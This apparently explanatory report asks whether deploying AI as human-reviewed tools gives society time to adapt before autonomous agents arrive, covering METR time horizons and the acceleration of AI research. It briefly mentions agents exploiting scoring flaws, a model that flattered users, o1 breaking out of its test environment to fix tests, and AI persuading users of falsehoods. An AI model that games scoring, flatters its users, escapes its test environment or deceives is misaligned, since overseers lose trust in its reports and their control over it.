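# Whether Integrating AI into Human Work Gives Society Time to Adapt, and What Would Make It Succeed

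## The claim and how it can be tested

Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into human work means building it into the tools, workflows and institutions people already work through. For example, a code editor proposes the next lines of a program, a hospital's record system summarises a patient's history, and an accounting package reads invoices. In each case, the person who used to do the job still decides what happens to the result. Many people hope that if AI spreads in this way first, society will have learned to use and govern it by the time AI systems act on their own. That depends on whether AI stays under human review for as long as people and institutions need to learn, which may vary by field of work.

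### Tools and agents

In this report, an AI tool is a system whose output a person reviews before anything consequential happens. An AI agent takes actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

Suppose a small building firm uses AI software to process forty invoices a week. As a tool, the software reads each invoice, matches it against the order and fills in a payment form, which a clerk reads and approves. As an agent, it has access to the firm's bank account and pays without a clerk's approval, so an invoice that arrives on Friday evening is paid that evening. The AI model may be the same in both cases, but with the tool, the clerk has a chance to notice if a fraudster has altered the account number on an invoice. With the agent, the firm may not find out until the real supplier calls to ask for the money.

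Sources define "agent" differently. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the word for systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that AI company's models, counts any system with the means to act, even if a person approves every action. The wider definition is more convenient because it separates whether a system is an agent from its autonomy, the degree to which it acts without a person approving each step.

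Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. In the building firm, the clerk is an operator when she runs the payments herself and asks the software for help with a single invoice. She is a collaborator when she and the software split the invoices and she can take over its share at any time. As a consultant, she answers questions and gives feedback while the software works through the invoices. As an approver, she sees only the large or unusual payments, and as an observer, she can read a log and stop the software in an emergency. Around the approver level, the software stops being a tool, because payments now go out that nobody has looked at. Exactly where this happens depends on which payments the firm considers consequential. The clerk is an approver whether the threshold for her review is £50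 or £50,000, but the higher threshold lets much larger payments go out unchecked.

### Four premises

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The argument depends on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

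The first is that AI arrives as tools, so people review its output for some period. Without that period, society has no safe experience to learn from.

Next, people have to learn from using the tools. The clerk learns which invoices the software misreads, the firm's auditor learns which records to demand, and eventually a legislature learns which losses nobody is liable for. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a clerk who sees forty correct forms a week may mainly learn to approve them without checking.

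The third premise is that people finish this learning before the tools become autonomous. It does not follow from the first two, because people can learn steadily from tools and still not have finished when the tools start to act on their own.

Finally, what people learned from using AI as a tool must still apply to autonomous systems. A clerk who learned to spot wrong forms has little use for that skill once no forms appear for review. According to *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, software that only advises fails by giving bad advice, which may worsen somebody's decision. Once software pursues a goal within preset limits, failures come more often from mistakes in setting the goal and the limits. So the firm needs somebody who can write good payment rules and spot a pattern across a thousand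 transfers, and checking forms gives only limited practice for that.

OpenAI's position on this last premise has shifted. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, and it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as a kind of rehearsal. It now expects a continuous series of systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, but it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The fourth premise therefore depends on continuity, and the move from reviewed to unreviewed action could be an abrupt change for the clerk even if the underlying models improve smoothly.

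### The lead-time test

The third premise can be turned into a test. Let *lead time* (L) be the time between an AI tool's arrival in ordinary use and its taking consequential actions without step-by-step approval. Let *adaptation time* (A) be the time, from the same starting point, that users and institutions need to learn to use and govern the technology. Integration gives enough time where

L > A.

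If A is larger than L, A − L is how long AI systems act alone among people who are not ready for them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI tools enter company payments and hospital prescribing in the same year. After two years, firms let the software pay bills because it saves wages and most mistakes are small. Auditors, banks and insurers need five years to rework their controls, so L is 2, A is 5, and the time to adapt is three years too short. In prescribing, the law requires a doctor's signature, and the legislature keeps that requirement for twelve years. Hospitals, medical schools and courts need eight years to adapt, so L is 12, A is 8, and they have four years to spare.

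The field that adapts more slowly is the one with enough time. Averaging the two fields gives a lead time of 7 years and an adaptation time of 6.5, which looks like a narrow pass even though firms in the other field lost money in years three to five. A single verdict on "society" could easily be wrong in the same way.

Adaptation time is the harder of the two quantities to determine. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely it is used. The paper sorts measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. For the altered invoice, heavier penalties might deter the fraudster, a bank's check that the account name matches the number might stop the transfer, and insurance might repay the firm afterwards. Each measure requires different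 people to act, and A must be long enough for the slowest necessary measure.

By this definition, adaptation is a matter of degree, and it is finished only when expected harm has fallen to a level that somebody has decided to tolerate. The definition also assumes the AI's capability stays fixed, but developers keep improving their models. If a much better model appears in year three, part of the learning starts again.

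Society can also shorten A somewhat by preparing before a tool arrives, because A is measured from the arrival. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. Their example is road safety in the United Kingdom, where collisions involving pedestrians rose and later fell. Speed limits, public campaigns and pedestrians' own caution all contributed to the fall in deaths.

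The fourth premise limits what lead time can do. Suppose some lessons come only from watching systems take consequential actions alone, and these lessons take a further two years. They cannot begin until L has run out, so adaptation ends at L + 2 at the earliest, and A exceeds L however large L is. A longer wait would not help, but letting agents act alone first where mistakes do little harm would, because the learning could then start before the consequential actions do.

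### Able to act alone, and allowed to

Forecasts of autonomous AI often confuse the date when a system can do a job alone with the date when people let it. Part of the confusion comes from how autonomy is measured. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence about when a system can do a job alone, but it is little evidence about when people will let it.

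Zheng and colleagues rate each system twice on five-level scales, once for what it can do and once for what the company permits it to do. They compare this with an employee who is fully capable of a task but still has to ask before doing it. Their first case is a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and complete the whole repair from a general instruction, but a human supervisor approves the consequential steps because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream.

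The second case is a system that helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil restricts it to advice. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and they cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These two systems show that the gap between the dates can be deliberate, but they come from one company and do not show that firms in general are so careful.

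Anthropic concludes from the records of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic reasons that if autonomy depended only on what the models could do, it would have jumped with each new release. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent, though experienced users also interrupted it more often.

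These figures come from one product whose users are mostly programmers, and gradual improvements to the product may explain some of the smoothness. Still, they suggest that the experience that teaches people to supervise an agent also makes them more willing to let it act without their approval at each step, so learning may shorten L as well as A.

For a firm or a hospital, lead time ends when the organisation gives an AI system permission to act. That can happen well after the system becomes able to do the work, as at ExxonMobil, or before, as when a careless firm gives unreliable software control of its bank account. Zheng and colleagues designed their framework so that an organisation can raise or lower a system's authority without reassessing its capability. This is sensible management, but it means that if only a lack of permission is holding a system back, a quick change of settings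 can end the lead time.

The date when AI becomes able to do something matters far more for deliberate misuse. A thief who wants software to empty other people's accounts needs nobody's approval to use it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

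An attacker does need access to a capable model. The makers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, can usually monitor customers and cut them off. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, because anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The same capability can therefore have a lead time of years in hospitals but only months for criminals, unless delayed release can extend the shorter period.

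### Two expectations

People who have thought hard about these dates differ by decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, and the scenario *AI 2027*, both from April 2025, are the best-known statements of the two positions. In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will mostly function as a tool until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. Until then, they wrote, AI would not be able to operate alone for long periods. That claim soon became dated, since by February 2026 Anthropic was describing groups of agents that ran on their own for hours.

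Those who expect gradual change think the transformation will take decades. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide a technology's development and spread into four stages, each with its own speed limits: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and institutions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which he and Kapoor wrote later, says that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. They illustrate institutional delay with air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. In their joint essay, they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. If they are right, most fields have a long time to prepare, and policymakers have many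 chances to shape how each one hands work over to AI.

Those who expect rapid change think the decisive period will last a few years. *AI 2027* foresees continuous progress that accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In November 2025 three of its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and the joint essay noted that major AI companies were claiming they would reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2027 or 2028. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers a century of change compressed into a decade. Lead times would then shrink in many fields at once, and courts, schools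 and regulators might not speed up to match. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats this as one of two possible futures, and warns that if society cannot adapt to superintelligence in the "normal way", typical regulation will probably not be able to do much either.

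## How quickly AI systems are learning to work alone

A careful organisation will not let an AI system act alone until the system can do the work, so the organisation's lead time lasts at least until AI develops that ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known measurement of how fast this ability is developing. Its researchers measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. They call this length the system's time horizon.

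### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, used 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

Next, METR measures how long the tasks take people. According to its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task.

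An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, T is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of T at which p is one half.

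A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on the time a newcomer would need, such as a freelancer seeing the project for the first time. An employee who knows the project would often be faster.

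A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. A building firm would not let software pay its invoices if half the payments went wrong. METR also publishes time horizons for 80 per cent success, but not for 99 per cent. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The formula shows roughly how much the required success rate matters. If H is 40 hours and β is 1, a value invented for simplicity, the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Its horizon would have to grow 99-fold, or between six and seven doublings, before it could do 40-hour tasks with 99 per cent reliability. The lead time this gives depends on how long each doubling takes.

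### From seven months to under four

When METR introduced the measure in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continues at a steady rate, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

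where H0 is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months. With a d of 7, two years contain 3.4 doublings and multiply the horizon by about 11. With a d of 3.6, they contain 6.7 doublings and multiply it by about 100. A system that can do a week's work today would be able to do eleven weeks' work in the first case and about two years' work in the second.

The lower figure comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing the technology publication The Information.

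The fall in the doubling time from seven months overstates how suddenly progress sped up, because the estimate depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's January 2026 data gave seven months for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023, and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, and METR's older set gave 165 days for the line starting in 2023.

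Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had one of an hour. A trend line that starts in 2023 probably includes some of these easier doublings, although the horizon has kept growing quickly since.

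The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error is tolerable for forecasting lead time, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate.

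The best models' abilities are hard to measure exactly, because the tests soon become too easy for them. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon, at a little over five hours. That month, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In February, METR estimated that the time horizon of Opus 4.6, the next version, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because the model could already solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

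Cotra, who works at METR, then raised her guess to over 100 hours. By November, after METR had added much longer tasks, Faisal reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. That is above her first forecast but well below her second.

Cotra also wonders whether very long time horizons mean much. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among five people, but a team can divide a month-long project, and has to divide one that takes years. If AI systems could break projects up and coordinate the pieces, a reliable horizon of perhaps 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because people who do one piece benefit from understanding the whole. To the extent that it does work, society would have less time to adapt before AI systems can do large projects than the trend line suggests.

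If horizons at higher reliability follow a similar trend, as METR expects, the 99-fold increase in the example with 99 per cent reliability would take almost four years at seven months per doubling and two years at 3.6 months. A firm that needs this reliability and had planned around the 2025 estimate of seven months would have nearly two years less to prepare if the faster rate held.

### Work that a program cannot mark

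AI developers like tasks that a program can mark for the same reason METR does. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, an automatic check makes it easy to score millions of attempts. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

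METR's November update included tasks of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose tasks that matter for automating AI research, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking.

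Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that employees do regularly, which required gathering context and using tools, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent.

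*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

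When a model scores 82 per cent, an employee has to find and fix the other 18, so at Epoch the AI is still a tool. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so replacing the human reviewer with another copy of the model to cut costs would be risky. However, eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in under a month.

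OpenAI's figures for agents in its own research are similarly uneven (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks such records undermine the forecasts. He compares horizons at 80 per cent success. For the same models, an extrapolation from METR's data gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly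 between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Four months is also a short record from which to judge growth. Still, his argument about slower growth matters more for lead time than his more striking ratios. If real work improves at the benchmark's pace, even a large gap between them gives only limited extra time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. If Naam is right that real work improves more slowly, the gap widens every month, and lead time in messy work could be many years longer than in programming.

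This unevenness should make lead times differ within a single job. Checking an account number against a supplier's record has a definite answer, so software may soon do it reliably alone. It is harder to tell whether keeping an unreliable supplier was the right decision, so software may take longer to learn to make that choice. Even when software can do either task alone, a firm may not hand it over.

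### When AI speeds up AI research

The growth formula assumes a constant doubling time, which becomes doubtful once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It wrote that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

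The most detailed outside assessment is METR's review of Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusions. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

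METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The main evidence still public is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

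Outsiders can therefore examine the rate of progress but have to trust METR about its cause. The rate can also be interpreted differently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the public graph and suggested a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a milder one, because a jump in model size does not by itself raise the growth rate afterwards.

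In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps what a doubling would imply about the researchers. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra attributes improvements in AI capabilities to companies using more computing power for training and researchers finding better methods, which get more out of each unit of computing power. Suppose progress is 3 units a year, with 1 from computing power and 2 from better methods. To double progress to 6 units while computing power still contributes 1, better methods have to contribute 5, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two sources had contributed equally, better methods would have to contribute 3 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

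The second step concerns the researchers' labour, which is only one ingredient in finding better methods. They also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which in a standard economic model gives

R = √(E × K),

where R is the rate at which researchers find better methods, E is their effective labour and K is the computing power for experiments. If K stays the same, doubling R takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

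Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, researchers must be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

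The result depends heavily on its inputs. If computing power supplied a third of earlier progress, METR's lower estimate of 1.3 implies that labour became only about twice as effective by the end of the second step, and its upper estimate of 3 implies sixteen times. Other evidence supports a substantial speed-up, but not specifically a tenfold one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the quality of the code had not changed, he inferred that researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had described even a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely. A factor of at least two seems well supported, while ten depends on Cotra's model and on staff judging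 their own productivity correctly.

Lead time depends more on the overall pace of capability progress than on how fast researchers work. If capabilities advance twice as fast, a system that was four years away at the old pace is two years away. That can shorten L while leaving most of A unchanged.

### Shorter timelines and self-sustaining acceleration

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who also studies the effects of automating AI research, separates two conclusions that such extrapolations tend to combine. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power.

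The second conclusion depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating if a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 10 per cent each time round the loop, and the acceleration fades if it leads to less.

Davidson now thinks that the first link, from better models to research labour, is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in labour. He is less sure about the second link, from labour to total effort. Some economists expected extra labour to achieve little without extra computing power for experiments, and a twofold speed-up is evidence against the strong version of that view. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some better methods may emerge only when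 companies train larger models. Some recent progress, as with reinforcement learning, came easily, which suggests that the last link, from effort to better models, is slightly stronger than he had thought.

Cotra's model already contains a partial bottleneck at the second link. With computing power fixed, ten times the labour makes the search for better methods only about three times as fast. Judgement could be another obstacle, because full automation requires AI systems to choose research directions, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. This weakness has not prevented a large speed-up while people choose the directions, but it is a reason to doubt that full automation will come soon.

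Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than society can handle. If time horizons also grew two to three times as fast, their doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8. The 99-fold increase needed for 99 per cent reliability would take eight to twelve months instead of two years. With a self-sustaining loop, the doubling time would keep shrinking, so a forecast that assumes a fixed one would put the end of lead time too late.

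Either outcome matters most where people remain in the process only because of the technology's limits. In the hospital prescribing example, the law required a doctor's signature for twelve years. A system that learned to prescribe in its second year instead of its sixth would not shorten that lead time unless its success persuaded the legislature to drop the requirement early.

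## Why people hand decisions over to AI

The law requires a doctor to sign a prescription, but few other decisions have this kind of protection. In most work, people who use an AI system decide for themselves when to stop checking its work, so lead time depends largely on what persuades them to stop. Writers on AI argued about this long before capable systems existed, and enough has happened since to test their predictions.

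### The case for AI that only advises

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, reviews a charity that studied the dangers of superintelligent AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. The Singularity Institute wanted to work out which goals would make a superintelligent agent safe, and he thought it had overlooked the simpler option of building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it.

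Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve a given result. A tool then displays the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers who can write the calculation can usually choose whether the program displays the action or carries it out, so he saw little need to build agents. He also thought advanced AI would probably work as a tool by default, because nearly all software already did.

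Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of their rivals. He replied that such a developer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has since proposed stopping development at the tool stage. Karnofsky also described a more ordinary way for a tool to gain autonomy. A tool that needed more data could propose how to collect it, and its programmers could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

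Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that reviewing a machine's advice might give people little control over it. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If an AI system proposes a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, scientists may have no way to check whether it would work. Asking for plans that people can understand creates another problem, because a system that scores well by persuading its users may learn to persuade them of falsehoods.

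Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without asking anyone. Programmers keep a person involved only where the person's advice is worth what it costs. A simple condition expresses this. Reviewing each decision pays as long as

p × D > c,

where p is the chance that the review catches a mistake, D is the loss the mistake would have caused, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

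Suppose, with invented figures, that the building firm spends £1 of the clerk's time on checking each invoice, and that she catches a mistake in one invoice out of 500. If the average mistake would cost £300, her review saves an average of 60p per invoice, which is less than it costs. If the average mistake would cost £5,000, her review saves £10 per invoice. The break-even point is a loss of £500, so a sensible firm would have her check only the invoices on which it could lose more than that. If better software then halves the number of mistakes, the break-even point rises to £1,000, and the firm pays more invoices that nobody has checked.

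### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could arrive as a tool. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could only answer questions. He was also right that the two steps are separable, but this has made agents easy to build. A developer can turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and sends back the results. In Claude Code, much of the difference between a tool and an agent is whether the user approves each action. The user does so by default, but one who tires of this can switch to automatic approval.

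Yudkowsky's point about cost has also held up, and so has some of his worry about persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its chat models because it flattered users. He was less accurate about how advisory systems would be built. He expected that doing this safely would require specialists who could specify a system's goals mathematically. Companies instead produced useful advisers by training models on text and on people's ratings of their answers. That does not settle whether the same methods will work for superintelligent systems.

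The writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger case against tools in a 2016 essay. He argued that agents would outcompete tools economically because they don't have to wait for a person, and that they would also become more intelligent. A system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time. If he is right, somebody who insists on a tool gets worse advice as well as slower action.

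The second reason looked wrong for several years because language models gained most of their general ability by learning to predict text that people had already written, without acting. It looks more plausible now that developers also train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks. An agent that can run its own program and read the error message will fix faults that a model limited to a single answer would leave in. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven as well. It cites an incident in which an OpenAI model, o1, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident is weak evidence for a general tendency. The supplement also says that companies build agents because customers want them, which would explain the spread of agents even without such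 a tendency.

### Quick decisions and important ones

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) offered a third view. He predicted that advanced AI would consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. Agents would be one kind of product among these services, and people could use superintelligent abilities without building a single powerful agent to provide them.

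Drexler accepted that competition would force people to hand over some decisions. In missile defence and financial trading, for example, whoever waits for a human loses. He called these decisions tactical, and thought strategic decisions were different because they are less urgent, have higher stakes and often have ambiguous criteria. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, so senior people lose little by making the final choice themselves. In the condition for review, delay makes c very large for a tactical decision, while D is so large for a strategic one that c hardly matters.

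Developers built a few general models that do thousands of different jobs, not the collection of specialised systems Drexler had in mind. But people mostly use these models for bounded tasks, and Drexler argues in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that even products sold as agents organise work into tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own.

The best evidence for his division of labour comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution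 ones.

The 70 per cent figure probably overstates how much planning people have kept. The study covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. Planning one piece of software is also very different from making the strategic decisions Drexler had in mind, such as those about nuclear weapons.

AI can also end up making strategic decisions without anyone choosing to hand them over. Suppose the building firm lets software pick the cheapest reliable supplier for each order. Each choice is small and quick to reverse, but after a year the firm may have dropped the timber merchant it had relied on for decades without any manager deciding to do so. Drexler suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make a quick gut choice. That leader would keep formal authority but would be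 unlikely to catch a mistake. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents even though powerful alternatives exist.

### How programmers supervise an agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources to record how people loosen their supervision of AI. Records from Claude Code cover whole sessions, so the researchers could compare new users with experienced ones. The company's API, through which other firms' software uses its models, covers more kinds of work, but there the researchers could examine only single tool calls (individual actions such as running a command or sending a message). They sampled 998,481 of these. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the records, so many of the results depend on its judgement.

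People seem to keep paying attention even with longer runs and more frequent automatic approval. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise Claude by stepping in when something goes wrong or needs redirection, instead of approving each action.

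This is plausible, but we cannot tell from the records whether users were watching during the other 91 per cent of turns. The higher rate could also come from experienced users attempting harder tasks. In either case, the new kind of supervision works only if the user notices the problem in time and somebody can undo what the agent has already done. Programmers can usually undo it, but if the building firm's software has sent money to a fraudster, a clerk who interrupts it a minute later may be too late.

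Users switch to automatic approval fairly quickly. Those with 750 sessions relied on it about twice as often as beginners, and at a hypothetical five sessions a day, a user would reach 750 in about seven months of working days. Programming as a whole has also changed quickly. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject, went on general sale in June 2022, and Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Programmers who then turned on automatic approval had had about three years of lead time.

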